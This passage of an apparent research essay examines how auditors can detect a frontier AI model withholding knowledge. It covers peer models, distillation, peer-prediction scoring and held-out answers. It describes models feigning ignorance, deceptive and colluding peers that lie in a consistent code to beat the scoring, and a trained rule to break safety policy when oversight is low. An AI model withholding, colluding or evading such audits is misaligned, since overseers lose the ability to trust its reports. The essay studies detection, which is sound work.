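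The auditor should test each peer's explanation by what it predicts, and a single explanation that passes is enough to make the subject's silence about it suspicious. The auditor shouldn't put the explanations to a vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which suggests that one well-informed peer may expose what the others miss, but this figure probably overstates the models' knowledge because 15 independent random guesses among four options would include the right answer almost 99% of the time.

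A peer also should not score the explanations. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. One large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. Kim, Garg and colleagues add that a judge undervalues models more accurate than itself, because it marks their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer is wrong. An auditor relying on a peer's scores could therefore mistake a subject's good explanation for a poor one.

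### How distillation and shared data erode independence

Developers often train one model on the outputs of another, which is called *distillation*, and they may not disclose it. An auditor therefore can't be sure that two models are unrelated just because different companies released them. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all the questions. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. By comparison, a Llama model that could process images agreed with the related text-only model on 97% of their shared errors.

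Such a test could help an auditor screen candidate peers. If a candidate shares far more wrong answers with the subject than other models of similar accuracy do, the auditor should look for another peer or ask both developers about their training data. Low overlap is less informative, because two models might make different mistakes in geography and still have learned the same habit of feigning ignorance about their own capabilities.

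A distilled model doesn't always inherit all of the original model's behavior. Casademunt and colleagues considered testing a model that DeepSeek had made by training an uncensored Llama model on R1's outputs. In their initial experiments, it gave false answers on sensitive topics much less often than R1 did. They suggest this may be because the Llama model was uncensored. A distilled model can therefore be a better peer than its training on another model's outputs would suggest, though this is one observation about censorship and they didn't investigate the cause.

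Models can become alike without distillation. Developers train their models on many of the same websites and books, so the models can pick up the same misconceptions. Text that the subject wrote may also be posted online and end up in a later model's training data. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to keep distillation from distorting their results, and still found that mistakes became more similar as capability rose.

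### When the newest model has no peer

A model that is well ahead of all others has no peer. The nearest match is often a rival company's closed model, which users can reach only through that company's own services. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its data from May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. Each might have served as a peer for the others. But an auditor can't inspect a rival's closed model or keep a copy of it, and its owner may withdraw it.

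Open-weight models, which anyone can download, avoid these problems but arrive later. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that the best of them had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and slightly wider than in October 2025.

An auditor can therefore save the phenomena, the exact prompts and the subject's answers, and repeat the comparison when an open-weight peer catches up. If the peer explains any of the 33 remaining phenomena, the auditor should add these to the 12 suspicious ones, except where the explanation became public after the subject's training ended, since the peer may have read it.

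One benefit of the delay is that the subject can't adjust its answers to a peer that doesn't exist yet. A subject that withholds only where it believes nobody can check may have said "I don't know" to questions that an ordinary model can answer four months later. The auditor could also tell the subject about the planned repeat and see whether it explains more.

But this schedule never covers the newest knowledge. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares models on another combined index as of June 17, 2026. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model was Claude Fable 5, which scored 60. An auditor could have used GLM-5.2 to re-examine GPT-5.4, but had no open-weight peer for Fable 5. A repeated audit also comes too late to inform the decision to release the model. It can still show whether a developer's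 training tends to produce models that withhold knowledge, which is relevant to the model's successors.

Four months may be too short an estimate for some audits. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at 6–7 months for cyber capabilities, where withheld knowledge could be especially dangerous, and at about 7 months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *how far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private ones. The newsletter Interconnects notes that the gap on Epoch AI's index has stayed at roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek released R1, but warns that the index relies on simple, standardised set-ups that differ from the tools people use with these models. These figures measure performance on tasks, and a model that catches up in solving problems may still be worse at explaining them.

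### Whether a peer can explain the subject's own behaviour

If the subject has privileged access to its own workings, a peer may always be at a disadvantage in explaining the subject's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, lists privileged access among the field's core hypotheses. Experiments testing whether models have such access have given conflicting results.

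*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* provides the strongest evidence in favour. The researchers trained a target model and another model on the same examples to explain the target, then compared their explanations. In one task, the target completed a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" while the researchers replaced part of its internal activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change and what it would be. In another task, the target received a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: B", and the explainer had to predict the effect of removing the hint. The table shows how often explanations of Qwen3-8B were entirely correct.

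| Explainer | Changed internal activity | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after training | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 5.0% | 8.9% |

If a frontier subject has an advantage of this size, a peer sets too low a standard. An honest subject should do much better than the peer, so one that only matches it may be withholding a good deal. The peer's failure to explain something would also be weak evidence that the subject couldn't explain it. The comparison can also make an honest subject look as if it is withholding explanations. If an auditor trains only the peer to explain the subject, an honest subject might get 5% right while the peer gets 54%, as in the last row of the table.

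In a further task, the explainers described what different patterns of activity inside Llama-3.1-8B represent. The researchers scored each description by how well it predicted when the pattern would be active, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. For ordinary activity, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 when describing itself, its close relative Llama-3-8B scored 49.3, and Qwen3-8B scored only 21.1. This is a dilemma for the auditor, because the outside models best able to explain the subject's internals are its close relatives, which are also the least independent.

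*Can LLMs Introspect?* argues that this pattern follows from the models' architecture and doesn't show introspection in the psychological sense. A model works with its own internal representations, whereas an outsider must first translate them into its own. The same experiments support this view, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 12.6 when it began with a random translation of the smaller model's activity and 33.8 when the researchers first trained the translation to match the two models' activity. If translation is the main obstacle, part of a peer's disadvantage is a technical problem that an auditor can reduce, provided the developer grants access to the subject's internals.

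An outsider can also make up for a lack of inside information by observing more of the subject's behaviour. *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes a 2025 experiment by Plunkett and others, who trained two GPT-4o models to make choices for 100 imaginary people. The researchers randomly set how much weight each person gave to features such as the price or size of a flat, and never stated these weights in the training data. The weights the models reported correlated at about 0.5 with the ones that drove their choices. Untrained models couldn't guess the weights, which suggests that the trained models had some knowledge of themselves. But an outsider could also work out the weights by sampling enough of the models' choices, which is how the researchers measured them. An auditor should therefore let the peer see the subject's behaviour in many related cases before asking it to explain any one of them.

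Karvonen and colleagues found no privileged access. Using cases from their CHIVE pipeline, they trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change its own behaviour, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same cases. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the same held with the roles reversed. If this holds for frontier models, a trained peer can explain the subject's behaviour as well as an honest subject could, so comparing the subject with the peer shows the full extent of the subject's shortfall.

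The result could also mean that the training failed to elicit what only the model itself could know. Every trained model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did by reading the transcripts, so the models may have learned only what an attentive outsider could infer. If a subject has further information about itself that such training doesn't elicit, it can withhold that information and no peer will expose it.

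The disagreement is hard to attribute to a difference between tasks, because predicting the effect of a hint is much like predicting the effect of any other edit to a prompt. Both groups also used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Karvonen and colleagues say they are uncertain why their result differs, and they cite an earlier study that found no self-advantage in predicting the effect of hints.

Until someone resolves this, an auditor can measure the advantage directly. The auditor takes several pairs of unsuspected models, gives both models in each pair the same training and materials, and has each explain its own behaviour and the other's. Let *m* be the average number of points of NSG by which a model's explanation of itself beats the outsider's. If the peer's explanation of the subject scores *p*, the subject's own scores *s* and the threshold is *t*, the auditor flags the subject when

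p + m − s > t

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* swapped explanations between model families and found an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points. With an *m* of 4 and a threshold of 12, a subject would be flagged if it scored more than 8 points below the peer. If *m* were 20, as it might be for questions about internal activity, even a subject that matched the peer would be flagged.

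## Scoring explanations by how well they predict a peer's

A peer can give the auditor a second explanation of why the alloy cracks, but the auditor still has to decide whether either explanation is good. NSG can be used for this only when there are outcomes to predict, such as the subject's behaviour on related tasks or laboratory measurements. When there are none, and the baseline lacks the knowledge to judge, the auditor can use *peer prediction*. This method scores an answer by how much it helps someone guess what another respondent said, so nobody has to know the right answer.

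### Paying raters without an answer key

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, devised the method for product reviews, academic refereeing and other cases where nobody can verify an opinion. Their example shows why paying raters for agreeing with each other fails. Half of all products are good and half are bad. A buyer has a pleasant experience with probability 85% if the product is good and 45% if it is bad. A buyer who has an unpleasant experience concludes that the product is probably bad, but still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next buyer will have a pleasant one. If she is paid for agreeing with the next buyer, she should falsely report a pleasant experience.

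Miller and colleagues pay her for a forecast instead. An organiser takes her report, works out what it implies about another rater's report, and pays her according to how well that forecast turns out. One way to score the forecast is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the other rater actually reported. If the buyer honestly reports an unpleasant experience, the organiser forecasts a 54% chance of a pleasant report from the other rater, and her expected score is

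0.54 × log 0.54 + 0.46 × log 0.46 = −0.69

If she claims a pleasant experience, the organiser's forecast rises to 71%, which she knows is too high. Her expected score is then

0.54 × log 0.71 + 0.46 × log 0.29 = −0.75

A rater therefore scores higher by being honest, as long as the other rater is honest too. Honest reporting by everyone is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that nobody gains by changing their behaviour while the others keep to theirs.

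The method requires what Miller and colleagues call *stochastic relevance*, which means that different experiences must give a rater different expectations about the other rater's report. This almost always holds for two buyers of the same product, because its quality affects both of them. It fails for frontier-only knowledge. If the peer has learned nothing about why the alloy cracks, the subject's knowledge of the cause doesn't help predict what the peer will say.

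### From raters to language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted the method to language models. Several models, the *participants*, answer the same question independently. In each round one participant is the *source*, whose answer is under evaluation, and another is the *target*. A separate model, the *expert*, predicts the target's answer with and without the source's answer to read. The source earns the difference:

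score = log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

If reading the source's answer raises the probability of the target's answer from 20% to 60%, the source scores log 0.6 − log 0.2, or 1.10. If it lowers the probability to 10%, the source scores −0.69. The participants take turns in both roles with no indication of which one they have, and each participant's final score is its average as a source.

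The researchers show the expert three earlier questions with the answers of two students called Alice and Bob, who stand for the source and the target. They add the new question and Alice's answer. They then feed in Bob's actual answer, rather than having the expert write one, and record the probability the expert assigns to that text. They repeat this with all of Alice's answers removed and take the difference between the two probabilities.

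The expert needs no knowledge of metallurgy for this job. If Alice writes that chloride attacks the boundaries between the alloy's grains, even a very small model can infer that Bob's answer is now more likely to mention chloride.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under this scoring if the participants and experts have a *shared prior*, meaning the same initial beliefs about how the participants' answers are related. They also prove that no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. They call a shared prior unrealistic because developers train models on different data, and their second theorem relaxes this assumption. If the models' priors come from the same population and differ only within some limit, a large enough pool of participants and experts makes honesty an approximate equilibrium, in which a model can gain only a little by deviating. Reducing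 that possible gain further requires more models.

Both theorems are about models that try to maximise the score, either because they were trained on it or because they reason about how to do well. An audited model may not be trying to maximise its score, so experiments are needed to test whether the method can still pick out its evasive answers.

### Weak experts and strong participants

The participants in the training experiment were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which was instructed to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, about a sixtieth of their size. The researchers used 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including mathematics, medicine and law, and used the correct answers only to measure the results. They first fine-tuned the Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher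 peer prediction score, which recovered most of the lost accuracy. This also worked better than the usual alternative of having a language model grade each answer, even when that judge had 7 billion parameters.

They also tested whether the scores reveal deception in models not trained on them. In each test, the participants were copies of one model, some prompted to be honest and others to deceive. The three participant models had 2, 8 and 27 billion parameters, and the experts had from 135 million to 7 billion. The scores separated honest from deceptive answers better as the size gap between participants and expert grew, and they still worked when the participants were more than 100 times as large as the expert. A judge that graded the answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size.

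Qiu and colleagues attribute this to how much the expert depends on the source. A strong expert can mostly work out the target's answer unaided, so the source's answer makes little difference. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so an honest source helps it a lot and a deceptive one hurts it a lot.

The scores are noisy on single questions. In another test with one honest and one deceptive copy of each model, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of the questions, depending on the pairing of expert and participants, so an auditor would have to average scores over many phenomena.

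The correlation between scores and correctness also depends heavily on the choice of expert and the subject. When the participants ranged from half a billion to 8 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.19 with a half-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert, so wrong answers tended to score higher with the larger expert. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues advise testing several experts on a few questions with known answers. An auditor should do this separately for each field.

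This method takes a modest amount of computing. Scoring two 8-billion-parameter models on about 37,000 questions takes 20 to 80 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 10 to 30 hours for grading one model directly.

### Who has to know the answer

These results don't close the coverage gap, even though a tiny model, acting as the expert, can apparently supervise one far beyond its understanding. The method checks a source against the target's knowledge, and in the main deception tests the target was another copy of the same model, so the honest copies knew everything the deceptive one knew. To be in the same position, an auditor of a frontier model would need a second copy of that model that was certain to be honest.

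Qiu and colleagues also mixed models from different families, and tested a model that had picked up misleading habits from ordinary training on human feedback. The trend was similar. However, the models in the mixed-family test all had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so each had peers of about its own ability. The participants in another experiment were Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The larger models generally scored higher, which suggests that the method can identify better answers, but none of them had instructions to hold anything back.

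The formula for the score shows what happens when the peers know less. Let S be the source's answer and T the target's, and suppose the expert's probabilities are accurate. Averaged over all the pairs of answers the two models might give, the score is

expected score = Σ P(s, t) × log [P(t | s) / P(t)] = I(S; T)

The quantity I(S; T) is the *mutual information* between the two answers, which measures how much one reveals about the other. It is zero if they are independent. Now split what the source could report into X, which the peer knows too, and Z, which only the source knows. Mutual information divides in the same way:

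I(X, Z; T) = I(X; T) + I(Z; T | X)

The last term is the information Z adds about the target's answer once X is known. If no peer's answer reflects Z, this term is zero, and the source gets the same score whether or not it explains Z.

Suppose, for example, that the alloy is equally likely to crack faster in warm seawater or not, and that both the subject and the peer know which. Suppose also that a trace of copper is equally likely to prevent the cracking or not, independently of the first fact, and that only the subject knows which. The peer, as the target, reports whether the alloy cracks faster in warm seawater. The expert gives the right answer a probability of 1/2 before reading anything.

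| What the subject reports | Probability the expert then gives the peer's answer | Subject's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both facts | 1 | log 2, or 0.69 |
| The shared fact only | 1 | 0.69 |
| The shared fact, and a false claim about copper | 1 | 0.69 |
| The fact about copper only | 1/2 | 0 |
| Nothing | 1/2 | 0 |

The subject scores log 2 for stating the shared fact and 0 for omitting it. The fact about copper adds 0 in every case. The third row is worse for an auditor, because the subject can also lie about copper without lowering its score.

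The reward is very small even when a peer has some information. If the peer also gave an answer about copper and was right 60% of the time, the subject would earn only 0.02 for telling the truth about it. At 90% it would earn 0.37, about half of log 2. If only one peer in ten has learned the fact and the other nine never mention it, averaging over all ten also cuts the reward to a tenth. An auditor should therefore look at the score for each pair of models as well as the average.

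Higher stakes help only if the peer knows something about the fact being withheld. Miller and colleagues point out that an organiser can outweigh a rater's conflict of interest by multiplying all payments by a large enough number. Suppose the subject values keeping quiet at 0.1 in the same units as the score. If the peer knows the fact for certain, multiplying scores by a little over 0.14 is enough to make the subject reveal it. If the peer is right 60% of the time, the multiplier has to be about 5. If the peer knows nothing, no multiplier works, because any multiple of zero is zero.

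Several well-known scoring schemes share this limit, including the 2005 original. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) show in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* that these schemes amount to paying each person according to how much information their answer shares with a peer's.

### Does the method penalise leaving things out?

Qiu and colleagues write that their scoring penalises answers that leave out information as well as deceptive ones. The proof guarantees a penalty for an omission only when the omitted information would have helped to predict some target's answer. In that case, honesty has a higher expected score than leaving the information out. Otherwise, the two expected scores are equal. The theorem therefore guarantees no penalty for leaving out knowledge that only the frontier model has, which is why omitting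 the fact about copper does not lower the score in the table.

*Truthful Information Elicitation from Hybrid Crowds* (2021) calls a mechanism *truthful* if honesty is an equilibrium and *strictly truthful* if anyone who is alone in being dishonest does worse. Miller and colleagues could prove the strict version because they assumed stochastic relevance. An audit of knowledge that only the frontier model has must rely on the weaker version.

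With a real expert model, the subject's greater knowledge may even lower its score. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, warn that sophisticated respondents may withhold information when they expect to be compared with people who lack it. Their example is the question of which American state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. Someone who knows this and expects payment for matching the others may say Florida. Under the score used by Qiu and colleagues, a subject could still do well by writing that the answer is Maine and that most people would say Florida, since this helps the expert predict both kinds of target. A subject that writes only that the answer is Maine might lead a naive expert to predict the same answer from the peer, which would lower the subject's score.

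The problem gets worse when everyone can easily agree on something superficial. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) analyses an extreme case in which all respondents can see, without effort, a signal unrelated to the quality of what they are rating. Because they agree on it perfectly, peer prediction can reward them more for reporting that signal than for a careful judgement. In an audit, two models might make the same textbook remarks about corrosion and get most of the available score for them.

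Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) propose a fix that arranges information in levels by the effort needed to obtain it, and pays for each level only what it adds to the levels below. In their example, people grade an essay by its length, its writing or its real quality. A grader who checks only length and writing shares 0.919 units of information with a colleague who judges all three, and a grader who also judges quality shares 0.931, so the extra work earns little more. Once the scheme subtracts what length and writing already reveal, the figures are 0.004 and 0.012. The organiser can then multiply the remaining information by a large number, about 424 in their worked solution, to make judging quality worth the effort.

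An auditor could use the same idea to stop textbook remarks from dominating the score. The auditor would give the expert the baseline's explanation first, then credit the subject only for what its explanation adds to the prediction of the peer's answer. But this works only if at least two respondents find it worthwhile to report the highest level, since each needs the other as a reference. A frontier model with no peer has no such reference.

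An auditor may be able to save a new frontier model's answers and score them once a peer appears. Until then, the model is like the last rater in a sequence that Miller and colleagues consider, where each rater is scored against the next. The last rater has no incentive either to lie or to tell the truth. Miller and colleagues suggest keeping some earlier reports secret and scoring the last rater against those. This works for products because the earlier raters have tried the same product, but it doesn't help with knowledge that only the frontier model has.

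In the invented audit, the method would be most useful on the 25 phenomena that the peer explained and the baseline didn't. The baseline could serve as the expert there, so the auditor could make some use of a trusted model even on phenomena that model doesn't understand. If the subject said it didn't know on 12 of these, it would score about 0 on them, and its explanations of the other 13 should score higher if they have anything in common with the peer's. On the remaining 33 phenomena, the peer only said that it didn't know. The expert would predict that reply whatever the subject wrote, so a complete explanation, an invented one and a refusal would all score close to 0.

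### When the peers hold back too

The theorems of Qiu and colleagues cover a model that deceives on its own, but not several participants that collude, which the paper describes as a hard problem that needs more research. In their first experiments on collusion, with four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but deceptive copies scored better when two or three of the four were deceptive. With a much smaller expert of 360 million parameters, honest copies mostly still scored better, although the results were inconsistent when three of the four participants were deceptive.

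The models don't need a plan to withhold what they know. If the subject and the peer both say "I don't know" about warm seawater, although both know the answer, each scores 0. If only the subject switches to explaining, it still scores 0, because the expert was already certain that the peer would say "I don't know". Withholding by both models is therefore also an equilibrium, though a worse one, since each would score log 2 if both were honest.

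Uninformative equilibria like these are a long-standing concern in this field. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) presents a mechanism in which no equilibrium gives a higher reward than honesty, and honesty is rewarded strictly more than answering without looking at the question. This gives respondents a good reason to prefer the honest equilibrium, but a model already in a silent equilibrium still can't get out of it by changing only its own answers.

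Models could also lie together without lowering their scores. If both always report the opposite of the truth about warm seawater, an expert that has seen the pattern in earlier answers can predict one report from the other perfectly, and each model earns log 2. Mutual information depends only on how well one answer predicts the other, so it is the same for a consistent code as for the truth. The first theorem rules out equilibria that score higher than honesty, but not ones that tie with it. Such a code would be harder for two models to keep up in long written explanations than in a single yes or no.

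Miller and colleagues suggest choosing each rater's reference at random after the reports are submitted, looking for suspicious patterns in the ratings, and sometimes paying an outside expert to evaluate the product. Random choice makes it harder for raters to coordinate. It does little when models withhold the same things because they had similar training, since any reference the auditor draws may withhold them too.

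Miller and colleagues also mention that an organiser who has independent information about the product can, more simply, pay raters by how well their reports predict that information. An auditor can do the same for a phenomenon whose true explanation they already have. The auditor can use that explanation in place of the target, so the subject can earn credit for knowledge that no other model has.

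## Testing on phenomena whose true explanation has been kept back

*Held-out ground truth* is a true explanation that the auditor has and the subject hasn't seen. It helps with the coverage gap if the baseline can't find that explanation.

Having the true explanation also limits how much the subject can hide. If the subject could score *c*, the baseline scores *b* and the threshold is *t*, the subject can withhold (c − b) + t points of NSG unnoticed. The auditor can replace *b* with the score of the true explanation. If the subject could have given that explanation, c − b is zero and it can withhold only *t*. With a threshold of 12 points, a subject that could reach 60% can withhold everything when the baseline scores 0, but only 12 points when the auditor has the true explanation. This limit doesn't hold if the subject couldn't have given the true explanation, and it may not know it.

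Auditors can obtain such explanations by planting a cause, running experiments, borrowing unpublished results or waiting for an outcome.

### Planting the cause

Auditors can be most certain of why a model did something when they caused it themselves. For example, they can add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", and run the question with and without it. If the model picks B only when the hint is there, the hint explains the answer.

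Models with no known reason to hide anything often do badly on this test. Karvonen and colleagues trained a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model to explain its own behaviour, which raised its accuracy in attributing its answers to such hints from 59% to only 68%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 64% by reading the same transcripts. An auditor who treated every missed hint as withholding would therefore wrongly conclude that many honest models were hiding something.

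The baseline can also see any hint in the transcript and may guess its effect. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a way to hide the cause. The researchers put a trait, such as speaking like a pirate, into a model's system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. They then trained the model to explain its response without seeing those instructions. In an audit, the subject would still see the instructions but the baseline would not. The trait would have to be subtler than pirate speech, so that the baseline couldn't guess it. If the subject then gave an empty or false explanation, that would be good evidence of withholding, as long as the auditor had told it that the instructions weren't confidential.

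Auditors can also train a cause into a model's weights. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues did this with 720 versions of a small Gemma model. Each version learned to answer yes or no by its own hidden rule, based on one to four of the ten facts in the prompt. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy. It might say yes when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. The other seven facts, such as the user's trust score, would then make no difference.

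The researchers trained some models to state their real rule, some to state a false rule based on other facts, and some to give only the answer. An outside agent saw ten of a model's answers, used GPT-5.1 to infer the rule, and used GPT-4.1 to predict the model's other 90 answers. Truthful explanations raised the agent's accuracy from 73.0% to 81.8%, while false ones lowered it from 75.0% to 73.1%. The NSG formula converts those changes to scores of about 33% and −8%. These scores give an auditor some idea of how far NSG can fall when a model misleads, which the earlier NSG experiments couldn't show.

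Some of these rules would be much too hard for a baseline that saw only the answers. Without an explanation, the agent was right 94.4% of the time on rules based on one fact but only 57.2% of the time on rules based on four, which is not much better than guessing.

However, planted causes may be easier to uncover than natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues note that narrow training often leaves traces, such as a concept that appears in the model's internal activity but not in the prompt. Several tools could find those traces but didn't help with natural behaviour, whose cause is usually something in the prompt. Tests that use hints may also overstate how well a method works. The same paper cites a training method that gained 35 percentage points on a hint test but only 2 on a more general set of questions.

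### Finding the cause by experiment

The CHIVE pipeline, which traced Gemma's mistake about the randomNum function to the function's parameter names, finds causes that nobody planted. An investigating agent edits the prompt and measures the effects, then a separate judge reviews how well the experiments support the explanation. In one case, a model had replaced a user's data with a sine wave while converting code to MATLAB. It did the same with other MATLAB prompts but never with R or JavaScript, so the likely cause was a habit specific to MATLAB. A baseline that read only the original transcript would probably not have discovered this.

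Karvonen and colleagues score models only on the measured results, because they expect many of these explanations to be partly wrong or to miss important causes. A claim that a certain edit changes a behaviour counts as true if the edit shifted the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it shifted it by at most 15. Even the false claims are plausible, because the investigator thought each edit was worth testing. An auditor can score the subject in the same way, by checking whether its explanation helps a reader tell the edits that mattered from those that didn't.

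Because the results come from measurement, they are valid even if the investigator is less capable than the subject. Investigations usually cost one or two dollars, and a cheaper Qwen model ran successful ones for less than a tenth of that. But a more capable investigator can explore more hypotheses, and for a frontier subject the only investigator of similar ability may be the subject itself. Karvonen and colleagues had the large Qwen model investigate its own behaviour. A subject trying to hide a cause couldn't change the measurements, but it could avoid proposing the experiment that would reveal that cause.

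The method also fails when no edit to the prompt isolates the cause. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model that may have acted differently because it suspected a test but never mentioned this. For facts about the world, the auditor needs laboratory experiments rather than prompt edits. Experiments that vary the salt, temperature and copper content could show why the alloy cracks, but each case would cost far more than two dollars.

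### Borrowing unpublished results

Researchers often know a result for months before they publish it. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues used this delay to test AI systems in February 2026 (*First Proof*). They posed ten mathematical questions from their own research, each with a proof of roughly five pages or less that they hadn't posted online. They uploaded the proofs in encrypted form and released them about a week later.

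Keeping the answers secret was difficult. A note on Martin Hairer's homepage already contained a very short sketch of the proof for his question, and ChatGPT quoted the note as if it contained a detailed proof. Joe Kileel's question was a variant of a theorem he had published in 2024, so a model that found that paper would have had an advantage. Tamara Kolda received a better solution than her own and then found its main idea in an older paper. The mathematicians had also tried the questions on commercial models beforehand. They turned off data sharing, but Google still kept the conversations for 3 days and OpenAI for 30.

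In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) took more precautions. They ran preliminary tests only through services that retained no data, and they dropped two candidate problems after models found the result, or an easy way to derive it, in the existing literature. Even so, three systems solved one of the ten remaining problems by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published for a similar one.

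In the third batch, a frontier model solved problems with known answers that a weaker model couldn't, which is the combination an auditor needs. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had solved seven of ten new problems, while a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 had solved none. If Astra had claimed not to know how to solve one of those seven, a comparison with Kimi K3 would have shown no shortfall, but the mathematicians would at least have known that a short proof existed.

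A case from biology raises more doubts about whether an unpublished explanation is really secret. In 2025, José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London tested AI co-scientist, a Google system that proposes research hypotheses. They asked it how certain pieces of DNA that depend on viruses to spread could occur in many species of bacteria. Their unpublished experiments had shown that this DNA uses tails from different viruses, which lets it enter different bacteria. The system ranked this explanation first. But the group had published a paper in 2023 on how the same kind of DNA takes tails from viruses, and New Scientist reported that the system had access to that paper. Penadés told the magazine that all the parts of the answer were already in print and that the system had put them together.

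Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum from repeating a published solution to combining known techniques in a way that counts as genuine research. They say it can be hard to judge where a solution falls, and that even a controlled benchmark doesn't solve this problem.

A leaked answer affects an audit for withholding differently from a test of ability. If the answer was public, the subject probably knows it, so its silence is more suspicious. But a subject that recognises a published result may also assume that the auditor knows it. A full explanation is then no evidence of how the subject behaves when it believes nobody can check.

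### Waiting for the outcome

An auditor can avoid leaked answers by asking questions that nobody can answer yet. For example, the auditor could put 50 samples of the alloy in seawater for six months, ask the subject at the start to explain what causes cracking and predict which samples will crack, and then compare its predictions with the results. In mathematics, the auditor could save the subject's unsuccessful attempts at open problems and return to them as other people publish proofs. The rapid progress on FrontierMath Erdős suggests that the wait could be short.

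However, an outcome doesn't show what the subject could have known. Suppose half of the samples crack, and the subject gave each one a 50% chance of cracking. Its forecasts are perfectly *calibrated*, meaning that events happen as often as it said they would. An ignorant subject would give these forecasts, and so might one that knew which samples would crack but didn't want to say. To tell them apart, the auditor would need other evidence, such as a peer's more confident and more accurate forecasts. An honest expert can also be unlucky, so the auditor should judge many forecasts together.

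### Telling ignorance from withholding

With all four sources, the auditor knows that there was something to explain, but not whether the subject could have explained it. One of the February questions from First Proof, set by Daniel Spielman, asked whether a constant with certain properties exists for every graph. ChatGPT said it couldn't answer, but proved that any such constant could be at most 1/2. Spielman had a full answer, but the auditor can't tell from this whether ChatGPT had one too.

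An incomplete answer is just as ambiguous. In the second batch, referees often found that AI systems explained the routine parts of a proof in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest steps. A subject might write this way because it wanted to withhold the crucial part of an explanation or because it couldn't work it out.

The auditor should therefore give the subject more time and more attempts before suspecting it. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) gave each system one try at each of ten problems. ProofCouncil, which combines Astra with several Claude and Gemini models, solved nine, including at least two that Astra alone had missed. It cost $1,888, compared with $36 for Astra. The other models may have contributed to those two solutions, so the result doesn't prove that Astra could have found them unaided, but it is another reason not to conclude much from a single failed attempt.

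#### Tasks that require the knowledge

Stronger evidence comes from tasks in which the subject uses information it denies having. Suppose it says it has no idea why the alloy cracks, but its designs for ship parts always include the trace of copper that prevents cracking, and its designs for parts used on dry land never include copper. It must have learned something about the effect of copper in seawater.

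In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, every model followed its hidden rule on more than 95% of validation examples. This shows that the information is in the network, but not that the model can put it into words. When the researchers prompted models not trained to explain themselves to continue after "yes, because", most gave no real reason or made one up. An auditor could easily have mistaken this for concealment.

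One way to test whether the model can express the information is to train it to do so in a separate role. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* added an *observer* to a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The observer uses the same network as the ordinary assistant, but its training rewards only accurate answers about the assistant's behaviour. In one transcript, the assistant falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked about it. The observer correctly reported that the assistant had not run the code.

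The researchers compared the observer with direct questioning of the assistant on five kinds of behaviour, such as flattering users, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks. On a ranking score where 0.5 is chance, the observer averaged 0.907 and direct questioning 0.776. Two larger models from other developers, trained on the same data as the observer, scored 0.684 and 0.647. This suggests that shared weights help, although the CHIVE experiments found no privileged access.

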